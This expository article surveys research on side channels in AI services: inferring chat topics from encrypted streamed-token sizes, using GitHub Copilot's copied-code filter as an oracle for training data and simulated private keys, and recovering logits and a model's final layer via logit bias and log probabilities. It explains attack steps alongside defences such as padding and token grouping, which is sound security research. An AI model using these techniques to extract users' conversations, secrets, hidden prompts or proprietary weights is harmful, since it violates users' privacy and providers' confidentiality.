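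The Auditor applied the same rule to every user and didn't adapt to anyone's browsing. It still leaked information because its result depended on the contents of a page that the hostile website had no right to read. Using the same rule for everyone protects users only if the rule doesn't take private information as input. Safari's cookie blocking meets this condition because it applies to every domain by default.

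## Encrypted conversations sent to the screen word by word

Encryption applies the same rule to everyone, as Safari's cookie blocking does, but the length of an encrypted message still depends on the private text inside it. Chatbots expose an unusually large number of these message lengths.

When a person uses a chatbot on the web, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, stops outsiders from reading the conversation. This is the safety limit. Somebody who can watch the connection, such as the operator of a café's wifi, an internet provider or a government, still sees the size of each packet (a unit of network traffic) and the moment it passes. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study from Microsoft, write the relation between the sizes as

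size of encrypted text = size of original text + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chatbots stream the answer for convenience, sending each token to the screen as soon as it exists. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and without streaming the user would look at a blank space until it was finished. But streaming may also let an eavesdropper see 500 separate sizes and arrival times, rather than little more than the answer's total length and how long it took.

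The lengths of encrypted messages had revealed secrets before. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) cites CRIME, a 2012 attack that exploited compression, which replaces repeated text with a short reference to its first appearance. A hostile page made the victim's browser send requests to a site where the victim was logged in. Each request contained text chosen by the attacker and the secret login cookie, and the browser compressed it all before encrypting it. If the attacker's text matched the start of the cookie, the request was slightly shorter, so the attacker could guess the cookie one character at a time. For a 20-character cookie with 64 possibilities per character, this takes at most 1,280 guesses in the ideal case, instead of up to 64²⁰. BREACH, in 2013, applied the same idea to compressed pages sent by the server. Browser makers turned off the compression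 that CRIME needed, but most websites kept compressing their pages because it makes them load much faster.

### From packet sizes to sentences

An eavesdropper on a chatbot only has to watch the encrypted traffic, whereas CRIME's attacker had to interfere with the victim's browser. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed how to turn the packets back into text.

They first picked out the packets that carried the answer. The OpenAI and Microsoft services they attacked sent the whole answer so far with every new token, so each packet was larger than the last by the length of the new token. If four successive packets measure 203, 208, 211 and 217 bytes, the three newest tokens have 5, 3 and 6 characters. Where a service sends each token by itself, the eavesdropper instead subtracts the fixed overhead from the size of each packet. They can learn the size of that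 overhead by opening an account and looking at their own traffic.

Next they divided the list of lengths into rough sentences. A token usually includes the space before a word, so even "a" is two characters long, and a token of length one is almost certainly a punctuation mark.

The lengths alone leave too many possibilities. If a sentence says that a woman has two things, one named by a four-letter noun and the other by a five-letter noun, nearly 800,000 pairs of English nouns would fit. The researchers therefore trained a language model on a large collection of GPT-4's answers to translate lengths into English. One version reconstructed the opening sentence, and a second reconstructed each later sentence, using the previous reconstruction as context. Each version produced several candidates, and the researchers kept the one to which it gave the highest probability.

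The attack succeeded in large part because chatbots open with stock phrases that they repeat across thousands of conversations. When the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, its success rate on opening sentences fell from about 55 percent to 5 percent. Weiss and colleagues also point out that refusals would be easy to recognise because they are formulaic and tend to name the forbidden subject, though their data contained no refusals. A refusal to help with a particular crime may therefore reveal to an eavesdropper what the user asked about.

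### How much of the text came back

The method captured the topic of 55 percent of opening sentences in 10,000 GPT-4 answers and reconstructed 29 percent with high accuracy. The published version gives 53 and 27 percent, as quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The preprint's abstract gives its figures as shares of "responses", but its results show that they are for opening sentences. The method captured the topic of 38 percent of whole answers and came close to the original in about 5 percent.

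Text was harder to infer from captured traffic. The success rate on opening sentences was 38 percent for ChatGPT in a browser and 41 percent for Microsoft's Copilot. It was 18 percent for OpenAI's programming interface, or API, which developers use to build on its models and which at the time sent tokens in pairs. The researchers examined 16 services and classed 11 as vulnerable, including products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and three more as possibly vulnerable.

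The study counted a reconstruction as a success if its similarity score was above 0.5, which is a generous standard. One reconstruction that passed had changed a sentence about foods that help with mental focus into one about foods that help with weight loss. The failed reconstructions were also fluent. For example, a sentence about cider in Normandy became one about coral bleaching. The study didn't measure how well the method would find one rare topic among many conversations, but errors like these suggest that someone searching for conversations about coral bleaching would also pick up some about unrelated topics.

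### Looking for a single topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could tell if a conversation was about a chosen subject, which is simpler than reconstructing its text. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They put each version to 28 models about 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted pieces of each answer. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

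*Recall* is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The study's main score averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier gets 100 percent, and guessing would get roughly half that in this test. The classifier scored 100.0 percent after rounding on conversations with Mistral Large, 98.6 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 91.2 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 84.0 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71.2 with Amazon's Nova Lite. According to the study's text, it scored above 98 percent on 17 models, but the study's table shows 12, plus one at exactly 98.0.

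For the most exposed models, size mattered far more than timing. One type of classifier scored 100.0 percent on Mistral Large from sizes alone and 64.3 percent from timing alone. The host also mattered. The score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6 percent on OpenAI's servers and 93.4 percent on Microsoft's. Replacing a model with a newer one therefore may not remove the leak if the server still packages tokens the same way.

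The test had only one target, and the background questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses, so it can't show whether the classifier could distinguish money laundering from tax evasion.

### False alarms when the topic is rare

Nearly half of the conversations in that experiment were about money laundering. Hardly any would be on a real network, so a high score in the experiment is weaker evidence that the method would work there.

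Suppose an internet provider watches a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering. Its classifier catches half of the 100 and wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000. It raises 50 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5 percent of the people it flags had asked about money laundering. In a test with 1,000 conversations of each kind, the same classifier would raise 500 correct alarms and one false one, and its precision would be 99.8 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations on the topic, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false alarms,

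precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

When *p* is one in 10,000, *f* must be about one in 20,000 or lower for at least half of these alarms to be correct.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to one. They estimated a precision of 100 percent for 17 of the 28 models if the eavesdropper aimed to catch a fifth of the target conversations. If the eavesdropper aimed to catch half, the estimate stayed at 100 percent for eight models and fell sharply for the others, for example to 10.5 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

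The study warns that these estimates are extrapolations, and they rest on very few events. A single false alarm would account exactly for the fall from 100 to 10.5 percent if the test contained about 2,300 background questions, a fifth of the total. In that case, an estimate of 100 percent means only that the classifier made no false alarms in that test. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 5,000 would probably score 100 percent, as would one that wrongly flags one in 50,000. In the internet provider's case, their precision would be 20 percent and 71 percent, respectively. The study shows that some services leaked enough to make a search for a rare topic plausible, but its results can't establish how many innocent people such a search would flag.

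An eavesdropper could also improve the odds by watching the same person over several conversations, since repeated false alarms about one user are less likely than a single one. The researchers didn't test this.

### Padding, grouping and decoy packets

A provider can obscure the pattern without giving up streaming in three main ways. It can add text of random length to each packet (padding), send several tokens together, or mix in decoy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried each on GPT-4o mini, which they chose for the summary because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

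| Fix | Classifier's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% → 92.9% | Extra data in every packet; amount not measured |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Decoy packets | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

They measured the padding on live traffic from Microsoft's servers, whereas they simulated the other two fixes on recordings.

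Random padding hides the length of single tokens better than the length of the whole answer. If a server adds between 0 and 31 characters to each of 200 tokens, an eavesdropper can't tell a short word from a long one, but knows that the padding totals about 3,100 characters, with a typical error of only 130. Subtracting that total gives a fair estimate of the answer's length, much as averaging repeated answers removes noise from a database. Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. Making every packet the same size and sending packets at a fixed rate would hide far more, but would use considerably more bandwidth and add considerable delay.

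Grouping worked much better on most other models, where batches of five removed most of the risk. The delay is small, since at 50 tokens a second the first token of each group waits 80 milliseconds for the other four. But some services that already grouped their tokens were still vulnerable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens at a time and scored 99.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 and scored 83.5 percent.

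When the classifier used packet sizes alone, decoy packets cut its score on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 percent but did not lower its score on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably reduced the attack below the level of a practical risk, at least with current techniques, even though it lowered the attack's score by only four or five points. A few extra false alarms hardly change the score in a balanced test, but they can ruin a search for one conversation in 10,000. In the main experiment, the attack on the Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 percent without padding, but its projected precision was only 2.3 percent when set to catch a tenth of the target conversations.

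### Who adopted the fixes

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and hosts AI models, began padding its streamed answers in March 2024 in response to Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the study doesn't name, declined to act or never replied. According to Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk*, OpenAI and Microsoft added a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text, and Mistral did something similar with a parameter called "p". Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably to reduce network traffic or screen updates rather than for privacy.

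iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. That is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper who only records passing traffic leaves nothing for the user or the provider to find.

### When another company's website undoes the protection

A provider's fix covers only the connection that the provider controls. A clinic might build a chatbot for its patients on OpenAI's model. OpenAI's server sends tokens to the clinic's server in groups, but the clinic's software passes them to the patient's browser one at a time because that looks smoother. An eavesdropper on the patient's wifi can again observe each encrypted token separately. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this arrangement in widely used web toolkits, which also lacked support for padding.

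The researchers measured the difference by asking medical questions on ten topics. A classifier identified the right topic from encrypted traffic 73 percent of the time for GPT-4o's API and 92 percent of the time for a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT models with a common toolkit. It was right 98 percent of the time for DeepSeek's own chatbot, which had no protection.

DeepSeek's traffic also leaked information through a feature meant to speed up the model. The model can predict several tokens at once and keep those that pass a check, so passages that are easy to predict arrive in larger bursts. The number of tokens in each burst, without their lengths, was enough to identify 73 percent of the medical topics. Token counts from the GPT-4o API identified only 11 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

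By this account, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protected their own chatbots better by grouping and padding packets. For APIs, Zhang and colleagues knew only of Cloudflare using padding, but McDonald and Bar Or say OpenAI had added it in August. The October paper may describe traffic from before that change.

*NetEcho* also claims to recover whole conversations with an average success rate of 95 percent, but the medical results call for caution because those prompts followed a template. Before any rewriting, the most similar prompts in the attacker's own collection already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, and the final versions scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The legal prompts varied more, and the method raised their score from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58, just above the 0.5 threshold for success. The paper also reports good results when some topics were more common than others,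 but sorting conversations into known medical or legal categories is easier than picking out one conversation in 10,000.

### Agents and their patterns of work

Research in 2026 has moved from identifying the subject of a conversation to identifying the kind of task a model is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. A classifier used the encrypted answers to sort the prompts into six categories, such as mathematics or summarising. It was right 67 percent of the time (the abstract gives 77 percent), compared with 17 percent for guessing. The size of the encrypted request alone gave 52 percent accuracy, because people who want a summary paste in long texts. The models ran on the researchers' own server, although the paper's full title mentions the cloud, and there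 were only 60 different prompts.

They also tested teams of AI agents on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. All the agents used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The classifier identified the task about 85 percent of the time when it had all the agents' traffic, and between 67 and 78 percent of the time when it had only one agent's, depending on how the team was organised. When the researchers trained it on one way of organising the team and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 52 percent. They didn't test whether it could pick out a rare task among common ones.

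Their most useful result for designers is that timing still identified the task in 54 to 59 percent of cases after every measure of size was removed, against 10 percent for guessing. Timing here means when the agents called the model, how often and with what pauses, and padding would not change it. Traffic on a real network may reveal less than it did in these tests, however. *ANT* (2026) tried 13 existing methods on recorded agent traffic and found that they often confused tasks that had similar patterns, and often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary work.

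## GitHub Copilot's filter against copied code

A filter on a language model's output can leak information to anyone with an account, whereas spying on encrypted conversations requires access to somebody's network traffic. Researchers demonstrated such a leak in Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code.

Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. It was trained on billions of lines of public code, and language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and reproduce them exactly. Licences for public code often set conditions on copying, so a programmer who accepts a memorised passage could break a licence without knowing it. In June 2022, GitHub gave users a way to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). The filter ignored differences in spacing when checking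 for matches.

This filter is the safety limit, and it operates alongside two convenience features. Users can type whatever they like and have Copilot continue it, and they can turn the filter off if it blocks too much. Debenedetti and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on side channels that they formally published in 2024, showed how these features can turn a filter into an oracle for the text it blocks. (They found related leaks in the removal of duplicates from training data and in filters that share a log of users' queries.)

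### What an unblocked answer reveals

The attack is a form of *membership inference*, working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Researchers usually define it as a game in which they toss a coin to decide whether to include an item in the training data, and an attacker who can use the finished model guesses the result. An attacker who is right only half the time has learned nothing. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), the idea came from research on genetic privacy in 2008 and was later applied to neural networks. Membership inference matters whenever being in the data is itself sensitive. If a clinic trained a model on letters to its patients, for example, anyone who could confirm that a letter was in the data would know that its recipient was a patient.

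A language model alone usually gives an attacker little evidence of whether a particular text was in its training data. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorised text, notes that membership inference, the attempt to determine this, has had limited success on the vast datasets used to train modern models. Developers typically go through this data only a few times during training, so any one text has little effect on the model.

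Imagine a perfect filter that blocks every sequence of a certain length found in the training data. If the system outputs a sequence of that length even once, this proves the sequence wasn't in the data, because the filter would have blocked it.

Proving that a text *was* in the data is harder. If the system doesn't produce the text, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may not have generated it in the first place. Debenedetti and colleagues found two ways to rule out the second possibility.

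### Testing with the switch and without it

If users can turn the filter off, an attacker can use it to test whether a text was in the training data. With the filter off, they give the model the beginning of the text, trying different starting points until it continues with the words they are looking for. Then they turn the filter on and enter the same beginning again. If the continuation changes, the filter must have blocked it, so the text was in the training data; otherwise, it wasn't. The test is inconclusive if the model never produces the right continuation with the filter off. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an attacker would have to repeat the test on a product that varies its answers at random.

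Some products keep their filter on permanently. An attacker can then give the model a repeated pattern, which language models readily continue, so that a failure to continue it is very unlikely to have any cause other than the filter. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its internal emails and blocks any answer that copies them. An outsider suspects that one email reads, "The board has agreed to close the Leeds factory in March and will tell staff after the holidays." The outsider types this sentence several times in a row, stopping the last time just before "holidays". Almost any capable model would supply the missing word. If the assistant does, the sentence isn't in the emails. If it writes something else, the filter probably blocked the word, which would confirm the closure.

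The outsider first had to guess the whole sentence, just as the attacker who exploited Chrome's XSS Auditor had to guess the account number.

Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this. Let *D* be the company's emails and *D*′ the same collection without the one email that contains the sentence. If *M* is the whole system, including the filter, and the outsider has typed the repeated sentence,

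Pr[*M*(*D*) completes the sentence] = 0, and

Pr[*M*(*D*′) completes the sentence] ≈ 1.

Differential privacy requires the ratio between the two probabilities to stay within *e*^ε, which is impossible for any ε when one of them is zero. The guarantee may still hold for the model by itself, but not for the product that people use.

A developer can't simply leave the filter out, however, because it is meant to stop the model from outputting memorised passages. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that limiting what outsiders can infer about the training data doesn't by itself prevent this. A developer who wants both protections may add the filter to a carefully trained model and lose the protection against inference.

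### The experiment on Copilot

Debenedetti and colleagues tried their method on Copilot using the history of tqdm, a popular Python tool that displays progress bars. They randomly sampled the project's commits, the dated changes that programmers save, and used only those whose code was still in the latest version. With the filter on, Copilot could generate the code from every sampled commit made after October 2021, so none of that code was on the filter's list. The researchers concluded that the collection of Copilot's training data probably ended in October 2021. As support, they noted that other OpenAI models of the period, such as text-davinci-003, had the same cutoff date.

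The results for code from before October 2021 were less consistent. The researchers mention several false positives, apparently commits that the test classed as missing from the data although they had been public early enough for GitHub to collect them. A perfect filter would have blocked all the collected code, but GitHub hadn't published how its filter worked, and the researchers thought it probably looked for approximate matches. Approximate matching doesn't explain these errors, because it would block too much rather than too little. The filter may have overlooked some passages, or the commits may never have been on its list. The evidence for the October date is therefore a clear rise in the share of missing commits in a single project, not the result for any one commit.

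It is also uncertain what the date refers to. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) described an updated filter that compared suggestions with an index of all the public code on its site. That index may differ from the model's training data. Microsoft sells a similar check to other developers through its Azure cloud service, and an early edition of the check's *Quickstart* warned that its index was "only current through November 6, 2021". GitHub later announced the general release of its matching feature for Copilot and Azure together, so the two may have shared an index.

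If they did, the tqdm experiment may have found the date when the index ended, whether or not the training data ended then too. This evidence is circumstantial, and the model and the index could both have come from the same copy of GitHub. Still, the test shows only what is on the filter's list, which is training data only if the operator built the list from training data. Microsoft now publishes the kind of date that the researchers had to infer for its Azure service, and a later edition of the same page gives 6 April 2023.

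### Recovering private keys from a simulated filter

The tests so far only confirm text the attacker already has, but Debenedetti and colleagues also used the method to recover text the attacker doesn't know. The attacker starts from a known beginning, tests every possible next token, and keeps the one the filter blocks. The attacker then repeats the process to find the token after that. As in the CRIME attack on login cookies, working piece by piece takes far fewer attempts than guessing the whole secret at once.

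The researchers chose private keys for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, because anyone who copies such a key may be able to log in as its owner. They ran the attack on three versions of GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. GPT-Neo doesn't come with a filter, so they built a permanent one that blocked every 20-token sequence in GPT-Neo's training data. They then added 1,000 keys to the filter's list to imitate a system that had trained on them. The models never saw the keys, so they couldn't have memorised them.

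The test was right more than 99.9 percent of the time about whether a candidate token came next. But there were over 10,000 possible tokens at each step, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about ten wrong candidates alongside the right one. After a wrong candidate, the filter normally blocked nothing further, but more errors could make the wrong sequence seem to continue. The researchers therefore counted how often each token appeared in a large sample of random data encoded in the same way as the keys, and tried the common ones first, since a token such as "Q" is far more likely to occur in a key than "omanip".

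With the smallest version of GPT-Neo, the attack recovered 90.3 percent of the keys, using an average of 376,000 queries per key. The middle version gave 90.0 percent with 338,000 queries, and the largest gave 89.8 percent with 344,000. The success rate hardly changed even though the largest version has over twenty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the smallest. This makes sense if the model only has to repeat a pattern and the secret comes from the filter.

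The experiment shows that an exact filter can leak its contents, but nobody extracted a key from a real product. An attacker would need a service that checks its output against private material. Copilot's was the only widely deployed filter the researchers knew of that covered a model's whole training data, and that data was public. The attacker would also need a long enough piece of the secret file to start from, because a filter that matches 20-token sequences reacts only when the previous 19 tokens are correct. Private key files make this easier because they begin with a standard header.

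The number of queries is another obstacle. At one query a second, 340,000 queries would take almost four days, and an operator might notice a user sending the same text hundreds of thousands of times with small changes. Approximate matching would probably also hinder the attack. If a filter also blocks text that differs from a listed passage by a single token, it will block many wrong guesses as well as the right one, so the attacker can't tell which is correct. Approximate matching protects much less against someone who already has the complete text and only wants to know whether it is on the list.

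### How the filter works in 2026

Copilot still lets individual subscribers allow or block suggestions that match public code, according to GitHub's current documentation. When a user blocks them, most Copilot products check each suggestion and its surrounding code in stretches of about 150 characters, and hide any match or near match. People who use Copilot through their employer can't change the setting themselves, so they can't compare suggestions with it on and off, but an attacker could open an individual account.

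GitHub made a larger change when it began telling users about matches. In its 2022 announcement, the company conceded that blocking didn't suit every use and promised to show developers where similar code appeared. This feature, called code referencing, works when the user allows matching suggestions. If a programmer accepts one, Copilot records the address of each file that contains the code and the name of its licence, if it has one. To test the feature, GitHub suggests having Copilot write a common programming exercise and looking for the matches in the log. Microsoft's Azure version is more direct, reporting whether it found protected code and naming the repositories (project folders) where the code appears (Microsoft, 2024).

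Code referencing tells users when a suggestion matches public code, so they don't need a side channel to find out. This is reasonable because programmers need to know where public code came from to follow its licence. GitHub says that under one percent of suggestions match.

The remaining privacy concern is code that used to be public. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, and according to its documentation, the index can match code that somebody has since deleted or moved. If a programmer publishes a confidential file by mistake and removes it a week later, the index may still contain it. Somebody with a copy of the text could then use Copilot to confirm that it had once been on GitHub. Recovering unknown text this way would be much harder, for the same reasons as with the private keys.

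Some newer parts of Copilot don't block matches. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the coding agent, which carries out programming tasks in the background, ignores the "Block" setting. Instead, it marks the matching code in its session log and links to the original. A user who has chosen to block copied code can therefore still receive it from the agent.

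No published study appears to have repeated either the Copilot or the GPT-Neo experiment, and changes to Copilot would make the original test harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) announced a new model for paying users of its code editor, VS Code. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the engineers trained the model to suggest nothing when an edit wouldn't help, and tested a setting that stops suggestions from reappearing after the user has ignored them. An attacker who gets no suggestion must now rule out more explanations besides the filter. A suggestion that appears with the filter on still shows that the filter let it through.

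### Private code in the training data

The new model's training data can also differ widely from the filter's list. Microsoft's engineers trained the model further on recorded editing sessions and on examples they generated from existing data. The filter compares suggestions with public repositories, so testing it reveals little about which recordings they used.

Some of Copilot's future training data may be private. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's terms have allowed it to train models on what individual subscribers type into Copilot and on the code around it, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub may train on private code that Copilot processes while a subscriber is working on it, but ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* quotes Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, as saying the company won't train on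 private repositories "at rest".

GitHub doesn't include private repositories in the filter's index, so users can't use the filter to confirm that somebody's private code was in the training data. However, the filter also can't stop a model from repeating that code to a stranger. Adding private code to the index would block exact copies, but it would also let users test guesses against other people's secrets, as in the system that the GPT-Neo experiment simulated.

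Which risk is greater depends partly on how often models repeat text that appears only a few times in their training data. *Position* argues that exact repetition is a minor threat for passages that appear fewer than four times. If so, a filter on private code would prevent few copies and might reveal more than it protected. However, that argument concerns pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. It may not apply to later training on a smaller collection, where each example can have more influence.

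Companies might also miss the problem when they test a model's privacy. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, most privacy evaluations of deployed systems use membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in the training data. If evaluators attack the model without its filter, they could find almost no leakage, even though the product with the filter reveals the same information to any user who repeats a sentence a few times.

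## Model interfaces that showed only the five likeliest words

The attack on Copilot's filter revealed what was on a list of code. Companies also keep the model itself secret, including its size and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Outside developers can use such a model only through its API. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that two ordinary API settings, used together, revealed part of the model.

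Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*. It then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The *log probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. If z_i is the logit of token i and y_i its log probability,

y_i = z_i − log(e^z_1 + e^z_2 + e^z_3 + …),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

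OpenAI's API reported log probabilities so that developers could see how strongly the model preferred one word to another. The safety limit was that it reported them for only the five likeliest of about 100,000 tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), which independently reported the same leak, suggests that providers withheld full lists mainly because they are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. A full list reveals a lot about a model and helps competitors train imitations of it.

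The convenience feature, *logit bias*, let a developer choose up to 300 tokens and add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of each. According to OpenAI's help pages, −100 usually blocks a token, 100 makes the model choose it, and values such as 1 or −1 have a milder effect. A clinic that wants its chatbot to answer only "yes" or "no" could raise the logits of those two tokens.

### Raising four tokens at a time

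To learn the logit of a token outside the top five, an outsider gives it a large bias, which lifts it into the top five, and the API reports its log probability. The bias changes both the token's logit and the sum over the vocabulary, so the reported log probability differs from the original. To correct for this, the outsider compares it with the log probability of a reference token in the same response, usually the one the model ranks first without any bias.

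Let z_R be the reference token's logit, z_i the hidden token's logit, B the bias, and L the logarithm of the new sum. The API reports

y_R = z_R − L and

y_i = z_i + B − L.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes L, which the outsider doesn't know, and leaves y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B. Therefore

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

Say that z_R is 10, z_i is 2 and B is 9. The bias raises the hidden token's logit to 11. If all other tokens are too unlikely to matter, the API reports about −1.31 for the reference token and −0.31 for the other. The outsider calculates −1.31 + 0.31 + 9 = 8, which is the true gap between 10 and 2. (The formula in Carlini and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before B, which would give −10 here. The version that Finlayson and colleagues derived agrees with the plus sign.)

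The reference token takes one of the five places, leaving four for hidden tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 therefore requires 25,000 queries for each prompt. The outsider then knows how far every logit lies below the reference token's logit, z_R, and can calculate the exact probability of every token. They still don't know z_R itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

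### From many lists to the model's last layer

One complete list describes how the model responds to one prompt. Many such lists reveal something about the model's construction.

Just before calculating the logits, a model condenses what it has computed about the prompt into a row of numbers. The row's length, often several thousand, is the model's *width*. The last layer has a fixed set of weights for each token, with one weight for each number in the row. The model multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get the token's logit.

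If a model had a width of two, its 100,000 logits would all depend on just two numbers. Once an outsider had two sufficiently different lists, every later list would be a mixture of them, some multiple of the first plus some multiple of the second. With a width of 2,048, this happens after 2,048 lists. The outsider therefore collects lists for different prompts until new ones stop adding anything, and the number of independent lists is the width. In symbols, if *W* is the last layer and the columns of *H* are the rows of numbers for different prompts, the collected lists form the matrix

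*Q* = *WH*,

whose rank, the number of independent columns, can't exceed the width.

Computers round their results, so real lists never fit the pattern perfectly. Carlini and colleagues calculated how much each independent direction contributed to the lists and looked for the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small it came at 757, and the researchers concluded that the model uses only 757 of its official 768 dimensions.

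Finding the width requires the logits of only slightly more tokens than the width, rather than complete lists. At four tokens per query, a width of 2,048 requires about a million queries, while getting complete lists for a vocabulary of 100,000 would require about 51 million.

Complete lists also reveal the last layer itself, apart from an ambiguity that no number of queries can resolve. If a company doubled every weight in the layer and halved every number going into it, the logits would not change. The outsider therefore recovers *WG*, the true layer multiplied by an unknown square matrix *G*.

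### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models. They extracted the whole last layer of ada for about $4 and of babbage for about $12, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. After adjusting for *G*, they found that the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007.

The researchers recovered only the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that both widths were right but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, and chose not to do it.

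Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 lists in February 2024, and the sharp drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted lists could only make the width look larger. That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found that its babbage-002 model had a width of 1,536.

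The two groups disagreed about how much the leak mattered. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and reported it to the affected companies before publishing, though they saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature. They argued that customers could use the lists to detect when a provider had quietly changed a model, or catch a company reselling somebody else's open model in breach of its licence. Neither use requires the rest of the weights, and knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better model.

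Their argument is persuasive for the width but weaker for the lists, which can also expose the provider's customers. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions before a conversation starts, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) is about reconstructing these instructions from log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged this use but considered it an existing threat that their method only made cheaper to carry out.

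### Allowing either setting but not both

Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers could refuse any query that both used logit bias and asked for log probabilities. Developers could still use either setting by itself.

OpenAI had already separated another pair of settings in 2023, when it stopped developers from combining the "echo" option with log probabilities but let them use either one alone. Echo returned the user's prompt along with the model's answer. With log probabilities turned on, it also reported the likeliest tokens at every position in the prompt, so a single long query produced many partial lists.

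A ban on combining logit bias with log probabilities would make the attack more expensive without stopping it, because bias alone still affects which token the model outputs. In the earlier example, a bias of 7 raises the hidden token from 2 to 9, and the model still outputs the reference token, which is at 10. A bias of 9 raises the hidden token to 11, and the model outputs it instead. So the gap is between 7 and 9, and the outsider can keep halving that range to approach the true value of 8. This works on any API that lets the outsider always get the top-ranked token instead of a randomly sampled one.

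Testing one token at a time is slow, but an outsider can raise several at once and learn from which one wins. Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of several approaches:

| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Accuracy in bits | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and the top five log probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 | 25,000 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 and the top log probability | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100,000 |
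| Bias only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Bias only, best search | 3.7 | 18.0 | 370,000 |

The second row describes an API much stricter than any the researchers knew of. It reports a probability only for the likeliest token, and developers can lower another token's score by one but never raise it. Lowering a token's score makes the likeliest token slightly more probable, and the size of that increase shows how probable the lowered token was.

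The extra cost also shrinks over time. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that anyone who has collected enough lists to find the width can calculate the rest of each new list from a small part of it. If the width is 4,096, about 4,096 logits are enough to calculate the other 96,000. Someone could also publish the initial lists for others to use.

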